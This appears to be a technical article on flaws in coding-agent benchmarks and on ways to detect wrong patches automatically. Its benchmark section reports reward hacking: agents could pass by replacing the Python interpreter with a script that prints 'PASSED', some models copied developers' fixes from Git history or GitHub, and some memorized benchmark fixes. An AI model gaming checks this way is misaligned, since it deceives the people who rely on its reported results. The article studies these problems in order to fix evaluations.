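After its audit of Verified, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 with *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.

OpenAI first used an automatic filter to check the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers judged each task.

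| | AI agents and a researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks where the main problem was weak tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |

These percentages are shares of all 731 tasks. The engineers found more than twice as many tasks with weak tests, but even their figure is probably too low. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, and the filter relied partly on failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal a strict test than a weak one. The engineers' figure also leaves out tasks with weak tests where they thought another problem was more important. SWE-ABS's stronger tests rejected patches that the original tests had accepted in most of the Pro tasks it tried.

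Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark, later repaired it with Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that they changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks:

| Main defect | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or setup | 247 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 141 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests contradict the instructions | 15 | Correct patches fail |
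| Weak tests | 34 | Wrong patches pass |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or the tests | 22 | Task is too easy |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

The 34 tasks with weak tests are 4.7% of the benchmark, close to the lower of OpenAI's two figures. One of these tasks was to add a cache, which stores data so a program can fetch it again quickly. The tests checked only how the code handled errors, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass.

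When the instructions were at fault, engineers added the missing requirement. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the developer patch, then wrote a solution from the new text, and the change went ahead only if that solution passed the tests. In one task, the program had to list the applications on a Mac. If it couldn't read an application's name, it was supposed to use the folder name, which was `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample`, but the instructions didn't say to remove `.app`. No agent had solved this task before the repair, but all five that Dan and colleagues tested afterwards solved it.

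They also found that an agent could pass without fixing anything, because the grading software ran in the same environment as the agent. If the agent replaced the Python interpreter with a script that printed "PASSED", the software counted the task as solved. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project before testing it.

On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the time. This suggests that most of the earlier failures by strong agents were caused by flaws in the benchmark, but it doesn't mean 99.4% of the patches are correct. The engineers discarded tasks they knew had weak tests and wrote almost no new tests, so any weak tests they missed are still there.

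### What Datacurve's percentages mean

Datacurve, which builds training data for coding models, criticized SWE-Bench Pro's tests in May 2026, before OpenAI did. It published its audit while launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, for about 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the problem.

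| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept the patch, judge calls it wrong | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Tests reject the patch, judge calls it correct | 24% | 1.1% |

The 8.5% and 24% must both be shares of all attempts. VentureBeat describes the 8.5% as how often the tests accept a wrong patch, which would make it *f* in the formula above. But it also gives an overall error rate of 32%, roughly the sum of the two figures. If 8.5% were the error rate for wrong patches and 24% the error rate for correct ones, the overall rate would have to lie between them.

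This makes the tests look worse. VentureBeat doesn't give the pass rate for these attempts, but suppose that half of them passed:

| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 41.5% | 24% | 65.5% |
| **Judge: wrong** | 8.5% | 26% | 34.5% |
| **Total** | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In this example, the tests accept 25% of the wrong patches and reject 37% of the correct ones, and 17% of the passing patches are wrong. If the tests instead accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones, only about 7% of the passing patches would be wrong.

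On SWE-Bench Pro, the pass rate was 15.5 points lower than the share of patches the judge considered correct. So according to this judge, the tests rejected many more correct patches than they accepted wrong ones.

The judge could also be wrong. According to the notes on *DeepSWE*, a conference talk by a Datacurve engineer (Shi, 2026), the company's later technical report describes these figures as disagreement between the tests and the judge, which isn't the same as an error rate. Datacurve also had a commercial reason to find fault with SWE-Bench Pro. But Scale AI, which had the opposite interest, mostly repaired defects that made correct patches fail.

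### Copied and memorized fixes

Some of the 8.5% were probably correct patches that the agent had copied. SWE-Bench Pro gave agents each project's full Git history, the record of every change to its code, including the developers' later fix. An agent could copy that fix into its own patch. Datacurve marked more than 12% of the attempts by each of Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as "cheated" for this reason, compared with about 1% for the Gemini models and none for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

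Datacurve seems to have counted these as wrong acceptances. If so, and if each of the ten configurations had the same number of attempts, the two Opus models' copying accounts for at least 2.4 of the 8.5 points. Copying is improper in a test of programming ability, but a copied patch is the developers' own fix and is normally correct. In the example above, removing those copies lowers the share of passing patches that are wrong from 17% to about 12%.

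VentureBeat reported that copying accounted for about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's, but Shi gives the same figures as the share of attempts in which the models tried to copy. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran many more attempts in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* and found that access to the history inflated pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9%.

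Agents can also copy solutions from the internet. While repairing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues noticed that one model had copied the developers' solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks.

Copied fixes can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If 100 of its patches pass, including 15 that are wrong and 20 that copy the developers' fixes, the share of wrong patches is 15% overall but 19% among the 80 that the agent wrote itself.

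What counts as copying isn't always obvious. In a case from *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, an agent was repairing bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The agent searched the project's history and found a commit, or recorded change, with exactly the edit it needed. The researchers call this leakage, and their standard setup deletes the history. *FrogNano* (2026) is more lenient and treats looking through older commits as ordinary debugging, even if the old code resembles the fix. It counts information as a leak only if that information dates from after the task's starting point, concerns the same issue and influenced the patch.

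Deleting the history doesn't help if the fix was in the model's training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django added a parameter with this name around version 4.1.

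OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt other models and test what they had memorized about the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the developer patch and details of the task description when given only a task's ID number. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce either the developer patch or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much this familiarity helps. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and rearranging or rewriting code without changing what it did. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The pass rates of the four models they tested fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Pass rates did not fall on tasks newer than the models, which suggests that the disguise hadn't just made the code harder to work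 with. Still, it may have kept the models from using general knowledge of Django, which a human programmer could legitimately use, as well as memories of particular fixes.

A memorized fix is usually correct, so it doesn't add to the number of wrong patches. But memorization helps some models more than others to pass narrow tests. A model that has memorized the parameter name `edit_only` can pass a test that an equally good patch with a different name would fail, so it would be a mistake to correct every model's score with the same *t*.

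### Tests that check behavior

DeepSWE is meant to avoid both copied fixes and narrow tests. Programmers, many of them maintainers or regular contributors to the projects, wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, so there is no public fix to find or remember. They also wrote the tests by hand to check what the program does, however its code is organized.

The notes on Shi's talk illustrate this with `runHook`, a function that runs another, user-supplied function. One test supplies an ordinary function and checks that it ran. Another supplies a function that takes a moment to finish and checks that `runHook` waits for it. Neither test refers to any other part of the solution, so the agent can organize its code in any way. Together, the tests also catch the common mistake of implementing one of two parallel behaviors and omitting the other, which accounted for about two thirds of the cases where Claude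 models missed a requirement on DeepSWE.

Datacurve's own audit found that the tests and the judge almost always agreed. Epoch AI also publishes DeepSWE results, but it takes them from Datacurve's leaderboard without checking the tests. At least two outsiders have checked the tests.

For the blog post *Auditing DeepSWE* (2026), kimjune011 ran each reference solution against its own tests. All 113 failed at first because the machine lacked a piece of software. After kimjune011 fixed that, four still failed, even when rerun alone. The cause could be a broken task, a test that fails at random or a change in the surrounding software. A check like this can reveal tests that reject correct patches, but not tests that accept wrong ones.

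Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, looked for wrong patches that pass DeepSWE's tests. They deleted one block of changes at a time from each reference solution and ran the tests on what was left. After excluding seven tasks where the complete solution didn't reliably pass, they found that at least one incomplete solution passed in 36 of the other 106 (34%). They nevertheless call DeepSWE's tests "the strongest official verifiers we examined".

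The 34% and Datacurve's 0.3% measure different things. The 34% is the share of tasks whose tests still pass after at least one block is deleted from the reference solution. DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines on average, so there are many blocks to delete. The 0.3% is the share of agents' attempts that passed the tests but that the judge called wrong. Agents may rarely leave out the part that no test checks, or the judge may have overlooked the omission when they did.

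Some of the deleted blocks may also have been unnecessary. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues deleted single lines instead, an incomplete solution passed in 50 tasks, but in at least 18 of them the missing line was only a comment or documentation.

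## Can wrong patches be detected automatically?

Benchmark researchers can usually compare an agent's patch with the developers' fix, but a new bug doesn't have one yet. Someone using an agent on a new bug has the faulty program, its tests, usually a description of the problem, and a patch that passes those tests. Several groups have built filters that try to detect wrong patches automatically, so that a person doesn't have to study every patch.

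### What wrong patches do to the people who read them

Reading patches takes time, and a wrong patch can mislead the reader. Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, gave 95 people, from graduate students to professional engineers, five real Java bugs to fix. Each bug came with a hint, either the name of the faulty method or one of two generated patches. Both patches passed the tests, but people in an earlier survey had found one more acceptable than the other.

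| Hint | Correct fixes |
|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 52 of 109 (48%) |
| The better patch | 82 of 116 (71%) |
| The poorer patch | 37 of 112 (33%) |

People with the poorer patch did worse than people with no patch, but the difference could be due to chance, since it wasn't statistically significant after Tao and colleagues adjusted for the bug and the person's experience. A poorer patch also isn't always wrong, although one of these patches deleted the code inside the loop that crashed. The better patches clearly helped. On the hardest bug, 70% of the fixes from people who had the better patch were correct, and none of the other fixes were.

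Let *p* be the share of patches people see that are of the better kind. Taken at face value, these results mean that showing a patch beats naming the faulty method only if 0.71*p* + 0.33(1 − *p*) is more than 0.48, so *p* must be above about 39%. Only 22% of the patches from the Java repair tools that Liu and colleagues tested were correct. Coding agents are well above 39%, though their mistakes may be harder to notice.

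A list of generated patches may not help developers fix a bug, even if one of the patches is correct. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), Cambronero, Shen and colleagues told two groups of developers which line of a C program was faulty. They also gave one group five generated patches for that line, one of them correct, but that group didn't produce more correct fixes than the other.

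### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score a filter by its precision and recall:

- precision = wrong patches rejected / all patches rejected
- recall = wrong patches rejected / all wrong patches

High recall or high precision is easy to achieve alone. A filter can reach 100% recall by rejecting every patch, or 100% precision by rejecting only the most obviously wrong one.

Precision also depends on the mix of correct and wrong patches that the filter is given. If nearly all of them are wrong, almost any rejection will be right. So it helps to also know a third figure, the share of correct patches that the filter rejects, which doesn't depend on the mix.

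### Rules against suspicious edits

The simplest filters look only at the edit. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, read the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced for GenProg's benchmark. They looked for edits that the wrong patches shared and the correct ones lacked, and turned them into seven rules:

| Forbidden edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Deleting a `return`, an `exit`, an assertion or an error call | A libtiff tool reports that a file has the wrong format but no longer stops |
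| Deleting an `if`, a `switch` or a loop | PHP no longer checks whether a function call succeeded |
| Deleting the only statement in a block | A libtiff tool no longer records that an operation failed |
| Deleting an assignment that a later `if` depends on | libtiff no longer notices that a calculation went wrong |
| Deleting the line that updates a loop's counter | The loop never ends |
| Inserting an early `return` or `goto` | PHP leaves a function just before the line that reports an error |
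| Inserting a condition that is always true or always false | `if size == 0` becomes `if size == 0 or True` |

Tan and colleagues built the rules into both tools so that the tools skipped the forbidden edits while searching. They tested the tools on 49 bugs they had not used to write the rules. SPR's output fell from 87 patches to 54, and all 33 of the missing patches were wrong.

However, with or without the rules, SPR fixed none of these bugs correctly and produced wrong patches for 34 bugs. When a rule blocks one wrong patch, the search continues and often finds another. The rules did make the search faster, and the new patches tended to delete less and to be closer to the real fault.

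A forbidden edit is sometimes the correct fix. On GenProg's own benchmark, the rules blocked one of its three correct patches, which deleted an `if` statement from PHP, and GenProg returned a wrong patch instead. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) similarly concludes that the rules take very little computation to apply, since most need little more than text matching, but that they reject correct fixes.

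These rules suit tools that pass tests by deleting code. They would not catch the agent's patch that let SymPy accept imaginary coordinates, because the patch adds an ordinary condition. Competent programmers also often add an early `return`, which Liu and colleagues' equivalence rules treat as a harmless difference.

### Comparing runs before and after the patch

A patch should change what the program does where it was failing, and change little where it was working. Xiong and colleagues turned this idea into a filter called PATCH-SIM. It needs the faulty program, the patch and the existing tests, and it works like this:

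1. **Generate new inputs.** The random test generator Randoop runs on the faulty program for three minutes. PATCH-SIM keeps up to 20 of its tests that reach the patched method.
2. **Guess which new tests should count as passing.** Nobody knows the right output for the new inputs. PATCH-SIM therefore records the sequence of statements that each test executes, called its trace, and gives each new test the same label as the original test with the most similar trace. It drops a new test that is equally close to a passing and a failing one.
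3. **Run every test before and after the patch.** The distance between two traces is 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer trace). A common subsequence is a series of statements that appears in both traces in the same order, possibly with others in between. Identical traces have a distance of 0, and traces with nothing in common have a distance of 1.
4. **Decide.** PATCH-SIM rejects the patch if any passing test has a distance of 0.25 or more. It also rejects it if the largest distance among the passing tests is at least as great as the average among the failing ones.

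The wrong median patch from the first section is short enough to check by hand. We'll call the student's three `if` lines A, B and C, and the line GenProg inserted N. GenProg also shortened the condition in A, but we can still count A as the same line.

| Input | Student's program executes | Patched program executes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (passing test) | A, return `a` | A, return `a` | 0 |
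| 0, 2, 3 (passing test) | A, B, return `b` | A, N, B, return `b` | 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 |
| 2, 0, 1 (failing test) | A, B, C | A, N, return `c` | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
| 6, 2, 8 (new input) | A, return `a` | A, N, return `c` | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |

In the student's program, the new input has exactly the same trace as 0, 0, 1, so PATCH-SIM labels it as passing. The patch changes the new input's trace by 0.67, far above the limit, so PATCH-SIM rejects the patch. GenProg's other patch, the correct one, added only a final `return c`. It leaves all the passing traces unchanged and changes the failing one by 0.25, so PATCH-SIM accepts it.

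The same example shows how the method can reject a correct patch. Suppose someone fixes the function by inserting `if b < c < a: return c` between A and B. That fix is also correct, but it adds a line to the trace for 0, 2, 3, which again gives a distance of 0.25, so PATCH-SIM rejects it. In a real program, where a test may execute thousands of statements, one extra check hardly affects the distance, but a larger rewrite does.

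PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of the 110 wrong patches and none of the 29 correct ones in a set of 139 that Xiong and colleagues collected from Java repair tools. It would have rejected 54 of the wrong patches without the new inputs, so most of the benefit came from comparing traces on the existing tests. It usually took five to ten minutes per patch.

Most misses came from a lack of good tests. In 21 cases, the failing test was the only one that reached the patched method. In others, Randoop couldn't produce an input that exposed the mistake. The researchers had left out two of the six projects because Randoop couldn't generate any tests for them.

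The 16 developer patches that PATCH-SIM wrongly rejected all changed which statements the passing tests executed. In ten of them, the program still behaved almost exactly as before, for example because the developers switched to a different method that does the same job. Agents' patches probably resemble developers' patches more than GenProg's, so this kind of error could be common with agents.

Xiong and colleagues also tried simpler filters on the same 139 patches:

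- Rejecting patches that cause a new crash caught none of the wrong ones, or three with more tests.
- Rejecting the largest edits would have meant losing two thirds of the correct patches to catch as many wrong ones as PATCH-SIM.
- Tan and colleagues' rules caught 27 wrong patches and rejected one correct one.

PATCH-SIM had missed 14 of those 27, so using both filters would have caught 76 of the 110.

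### Inferring what the program should do

Another approach is to try to recover part of the missing specification. *Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) uses a tool called Daikon, which records a program's variables while the tests run and reports relationships that held every time. These relationships are called likely invariants, and an example might be "the list is never empty."

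Invalidator collects likely invariants from the faulty program, the patched program and the developers' fixed version. It rejects a patch in either of these situations:

- An invariant held in both the faulty program and the developers' version on the passing tests, but is missing from the patched program. The patch has probably broken something.
- An invariant held in the faulty program on the failing tests but not in the developers' version, and the patched program still has it. The patch has probably left the bug in place.

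One of the bugs was an endless loop in a mathematics library. The loop was supposed to repeat a calculation until the answer settled. A deletion-style patch made it stop after one round, which passed the test. Daikon found that a counter of the rounds always increased in the other two versions, and that it always increased by exactly one in the patched version. Invalidator treats the loss of the more general statement as a violation, even though a counter that increases by one still increases. The verdict was right here, but a correct patch could also lose an invariant just because the tests happen to show a narrower pattern.

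If neither rule applies, Invalidator uses a trained model to compare the text of the patched code with the faulty code and the developers' code.

It rejected 79% of the wrong patches in its test set with a precision of 97%. That works out at 86 of 109 wrong patches and three of 30 correct ones. The researchers emphasize its accuracy of 81% and its F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines precision and recall:

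F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

But 78% of the patches in the test set were wrong, so a filter that rejected every patch would have an accuracy of 78% and an F1 score of 0.88. Invalidator is much more useful because it keeps 27 of the 30 correct patches, but its F1 score doesn't reflect that.

The larger obstacle is that Invalidator needs the developers' fix, so it can help researchers score repair tools but can't check patches for bugs that developers haven't fixed yet. Without the fix, it's hard to know which of the faulty program's invariants a good patch should preserve, since some may reflect the bug.

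### Learning from labeled patches

A classifier avoids running the program at all. It learns from patches that people have already labeled as correct or wrong. *ComPass* is a recent example, built on the language model BERT. Models like this can change their verdict when someone merely renames a variable, so the researchers first trained BERT to ignore such differences:

1. They collected about 485,000 pieces of unlabeled code and rewrote them in ways that don't affect what the code does, such as renaming variables, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and swapping the two branches of an `if`.
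2. They trained BERT to represent two versions of the same code by similar lists of numbers, and different code by dissimilar ones.
3. They then trained it, together with a classifier, to label patches as correct or wrong. For this they used 2,274 labeled patches for Java bugs, which the same kinds of rewriting expanded to 10,983.

ComPass had an accuracy of 88.4%, a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 88.7%. These figures imply that roughly half the patches were wrong, and that ComPass caught about 88% of those while rejecting about 12% of the correct ones. The test was more balanced than Invalidator's, because rejecting every patch would have been right only about half the time.

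Even so, the code alone often doesn't show whether a patch is correct. In the small function used earlier to illustrate incomplete fixes, `0 < x < 8` was right and `0 < x < 10` was wrong only because the function was supposed to treat 8 and 9 differently from 7, which neither patch reveals. A classifier can still do well if wrong patches tend to look different from correct ones, as they did when repair tools mostly deleted code, but agents' wrong patches are less likely to stand out. The training labels also contain mistakes; Ye and colleagues overturned ten "correct" verdicts.

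A large language model acting as a judge can read the issue and the surrounding code, so it has some of the information that a classifier lacks. But it is hard to find out how often the judge is wrong, and the *SecProbe* and Datacurve results don't show this. An agent can also write tests based on its reading of the issue, which at least give results that others can reproduce and inspect.

### Tests written by agents

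In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents' tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. They took 619 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several other programming languages. They gathered 82,579 patches by many models for these tasks, an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong per task. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's own tests, after excluding tasks where those tests seemed weak or too specific.

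Agents then wrote tests for each issue, and the researchers ran the tests on the old code, the developers' patch and all the other patches. Here are four of the 12 agents, by model:

| Model | Tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' patch | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Right about every patch for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 89% | 50% | 9% |
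| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 84% | 62% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | 86% | 67% | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 80% | 41% | 6% |

The tests rejected most of the wrong patches but also a large share of the correct ones, partly because many of the tests were faulty. A test that always fails, for example, rejects every patch, including the correct ones. On the DeepSWE tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 97% of the wrong patches but accepted only 34% of the correct ones. Its tests did much better on the Multilingual tasks, rejecting 83% of the wrong patches and accepting 79% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were the most balanced across all the tasks, rejecting 74% of the wrong patches and accepting 76% of the correct ones.

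In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start if the user listed more than one address under a setting called `default_bind`. GPT-5.6 Sol's test correctly fails on the old code and passes on the developers' patch. But it ignores the order of the addresses, which the benchmark's tests check, so it accepts a patch that the benchmark rejects. It also requires an error message when the setting is empty, which the benchmark's tests don't, so it rejects a patch that the benchmark accepts. The issue mentions neither the order nor the error message, so the agent's test and the benchmark's tests both rely on guesses, but only the agent's guesses could count as mistakes in the study.

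The benchmark also labels some incorrect patches as correct because they pass its tests. An agent's test that caught one of these would lose credit for it. Mislabeling can't explain the whole problem, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected about 50 of every 100 patches labeled correct. Even if 20 of those 100 were really wrong and the tests rejected all 20, they would still have rejected 30 of the 80 truly correct patches, or about 37%.

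The labels are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to catch plausible but incorrect patches. Every patch that Lu, Wang and colleagues counted as wrong had failed the benchmark's tests. The 89% therefore measures how well an agent's tests catch mistakes that the developers' tests also catch. Mistakes that the developers' tests miss are probably harder to find.

The tasks were also harder than average, because the researchers had dropped issues for which most agents could easily write a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Agents' tests should do better on ordinary issues.

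Training can improve the tests a model writes. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model on examples of test writing whose tests had been good at telling correct patches from wrong ones. The share of tasks where its tests classified every patch correctly rose from 1.3% to 3.9%. The model also got better at repair, solving 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 67.5%.

### When most of the patches are already correct

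Developers of filters for older repair tools worked with patches that were mostly wrong. An agent's passing patches are mostly correct, which makes filtering harder to justify. Suppose that 85% of the patches are correct, which is close to the estimate of 14% wrong derived earlier from Wang and colleagues' data. Here is what PATCH-SIM would do with 1,000 of them, if it rejected 56% of the wrong patches, as it did with the repair tools' patches, and 8.2% of the correct ones, as it did with the developers':

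1. Of the 150 wrong patches, it rejects about 85.
2. Of the 850 correct patches, it rejects about 70.
3. So it discards 0.8 correct patches for each wrong one it removes, and its precision is only 55%.
4. That leaves 845 patches, of which 780 (92%) are correct.

With the same two rates, PATCH-SIM would have lost only one correct patch for every 26 wrong ones in its original dataset, where 79% of the patches were wrong.

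In general, if a share *c* of the patches is correct, then:

correct patches lost per wrong one removed = *c* × (share of correct patches rejected) / ((1 − *c*) × recall)

A filter that rejected patches at random would reject the same share of both kinds. With 85% correct, it would lose 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.7, correct patches for each wrong one. The other filters all beat that:

| Filter | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Correct patches lost per wrong one removed |
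|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | *x*% | *x*% | 5.7 |
| Tan and colleagues' rules | 25% | 3% | 0.8 |
| PATCH-SIM | 56% | 8% | 0.8 |
| ComPass | 88% | 12% | 0.8 |
| Invalidator (needs the developers' fix) | 79% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 24% | 1.8 |
| Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 50% | 3.2 |

The rows can't be ranked fairly because the rules, PATCH-SIM, ComPass and Invalidator were tested mostly on the crude mistakes of older repair tools, while the agents' tests were tried on unusually difficult issues. The 3% for the rules is one correct patch out of 29. If PATCH-SIM caught an agent's subtler mistakes at half the rate, it would discard 1.7 correct patches for each wrong one.

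Whether a filter is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong patch does compared with the good a correct one does. If accepting a wrong patch does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, a filter is worth using when it loses fewer than four correct patches for each wrong one it rejects, and even GPT-5.6 Sol's tests meet that standard. If the harm and the good are equal, those tests do more harm than good and PATCH-SIM barely helps. Sending rejected patches to a person instead of discarding them reduces the loss of correct patches, but with PATCH-SIM, nearly half of the patches that person reads would be correct.

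## Would a formal specification solve the problem?

A test gives the right answer for one input, while a formal specification defines it for every input, in a language precise enough for a computer to check. The specification usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the result.

For the median function, the precondition is that the inputs are three integers. The postcondition could be that at least two of the three numbers are less than or equal to the result, and at least two are greater than or equal to it. Only the median meets both requirements. GenProg's wrong patch returns 8 for the inputs 6, 2 and 8, which breaks the postcondition because only one of the three numbers is at least 8.

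### How a verifier covers every input

A verifier is a program that checks code against a specification. It can't try all 8 × 10²⁸ inputs to the median function, so it treats `a`, `b` and `c` as unknowns. Here is how it could check GenProg's wrong patch:

1. It follows each path through the code and collects the conditions for taking it. One path skips the first `if` and reaches the line GenProg inserted, which returns `c` if `b` is less than `a`. On this path, `b < a` and `c` is not equal to `a`.
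2. It adds the condition that the postcondition fails. Here that means `c` is less than `b` or greater than `a`.
3. It passes all these conditions to a solver, which either finds values that satisfy them or shows that none exist. The values 6, 2 and 8 satisfy them, so the patch is wrong.

GenProg's other patch is correct, so the solver would find no such values on any path, and this would prove the patch correct for every input.

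Loops make verification harder because they can create an unlimited number of paths through a program. Someone usually has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time the loop repeats, which the verifier then checks. A solver may also run out of time, and no algorithm can verify every program.

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* argues that overfitting is unavoidable when repair tools have tests but no full specification. A full specification would determine which patches are correct, though a verifier might still fail to prove that a correct patch is correct.

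### What specifications revealed about older repair tools

Small programs are easy to specify, so researchers have used them to measure overfitting. In *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues ran four repair tools on the student programs from the California class. The tools were GenProg, Nopol, Angelix (which finds a patch by solving logical conditions) and AutoFix (which repairs programs written in the Eiffel language).

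The researchers wrote specifications for the six assignments, translated each plausible patch into C#, and used a tool called Pex to search for inputs that made a patch violate its specification. In *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria* (2025), Zemín, Godio and colleagues repeated the experiment without duplicate programs and with a time limit of two hours instead of one. They also ran Pex's inputs on the original patched programs to confirm that the failures were real.

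| Tool | First study: programs with a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Rerun: programs with a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 281 | 18 | 127 | 30 |
| Angelix | 81 | 17 | 89 | 23 |
| Nopol | 29 | 6 | 32 | 6 |
| AutoFix | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **395** | **41 (10%)** | **249** | **59 (24%)** |

(The first paper's text gives 111 and 41 for Angelix, but those figures add up the results from three different test suites.)

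Even these percentages may be too high. Pex explores a limited number of paths, so it can miss mistakes, and in the rerun a program counted as repaired if any of several attempts produced a correct patch.

Zemín and colleagues also gave the tools about 100 extra tests per assignment. For the assignment to find a median, these covered every combination of three numbers from −2 to 2. Nopol's plausible patches fell from 32 to eight, but it kept all six of its correct ones. Angelix's plausible patches fell from 89 to 36, while its correct ones rose from 23 to 33. Stronger tests can therefore lead a tool to more correct patches, though they didn't for GenProg in the MIT study. With about 1,000 extra tests, however, Angelix often ran out of time and produced only 16 correct patches.

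GenProg's results are harder to believe. In the first study, it timed out on every program when given the extra tests. In the rerun, 100 extra tests doubled its plausible patches to 256 and cut the correct ones to ten. Zemín and colleagues attribute this to GenProg's randomness, but a fault in how the tests were run seems at least as likely, given GenProg's history.

The rerun also compared Pex with held-out tests, using 2,120 different patches that another group had generated with Angelix. Of these, 422 passed the instructor's tests, and Pex found a failing input for 342 of them (81%). Most of the 342 were for one assignment, finding the smallest of four numbers. For the assignment on finding the median, Pex rejected about half of the patches that had passed the instructor's tests.

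*Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods* (Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues, 2021) found much less overfitting in a different set of programs. The study tested seven repair tools on Java programs with full specifications, and a verifier showed that about 59% of the patches were correct. Each program had exactly one bug, which may have made it easier to repair than a beginner's program with several mistakes.

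*Test Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (Nilizadeh, 2021) describes a collection of 597 such buggy programs. The OpenJML verifier detects the bug in every one, so a specification that missed the original bug can't explain the result.

Zemín and colleagues don't recommend their method for industry, because good specifications are rare and expensive to write.

### Specifications for real issues

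Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, had AI agents write specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. One issue concerns histograms in Matplotlib. If the user drew a histogram as an outline, the axis could cut off part of it, because Matplotlib had calculated the limits from a simplified set of points. Here is the specification for the corrected limits, translated into Python:

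```python
# Every point is inside the box
all(xmin <= x <= xmax and ymin <= y <= ymax for x, y in points)

# Each side of the box touches a point
any(x == xmin for x, y in points)
any(x == xmax for x, y in points)
any(y == ymin for x, y in points)
any(y == ymax for x, y in points)
```

(If there are no points, there is no box.) Without the last four lines, an enormous box would satisfy the specification, and the histogram could be a speck in the middle of the plot.

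The agents produced several other things for this issue:

- **An axiom.** The fix calls an existing function that returns the outline's points. The axiom is an assumption that this function returns every point, in order, when simplification is off. Verifying every function that a fix relies on, and every function those rely on, would take too long.
- **The fix in Lean.** Lean is a language for writing programs and proofs. The Lean version goes through the points and widens the box whenever one falls outside it.
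- **A proof.** It shows that the Lean version meets the specification for any list of points, provided the axiom is true. Lean checks each step.
- **The old behavior in Lean.** This version has to fail verification, which shows that the specification rules out the bug.
- **A Python patch.** It makes the same change in Matplotlib itself.

Ma and colleagues did this with two other verifiers: Nagini, which checks annotated Python code, and Velvet, which is built on Lean. They also had agents write requirements in structured English, which no verifier can check.

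The agents could see the developer patch and the benchmark's tests while writing the specifications. Other agents, who were not given the developer patch, then tried to find faults in the specifications. For example, they wrote incorrect programs that might pass verification and looked for inputs that made an axiom false.

The median Nagini file has 151 lines, which is a lot for small fixes. The median developer patch adds four lines and removes two. Checking is quick, though, averaging 6 to 26 seconds depending on the verifier.

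### Claude's passing patches

Ma and colleagues first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 issues without specifications, and its patches passed the tests for 85.0% of them. For each passing patch, an AI auditor then tried to write a test that the developer's patch would pass and Claude's would fail. When patches that failed such a test were also counted as failures, the pass rate fell to 58.2% of the 500 issues.

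The paper describes the gap of 26.8 percentage points as 26.8% of the passing patches, but it is a share of all 500 issues. The auditor found a difference for 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%.

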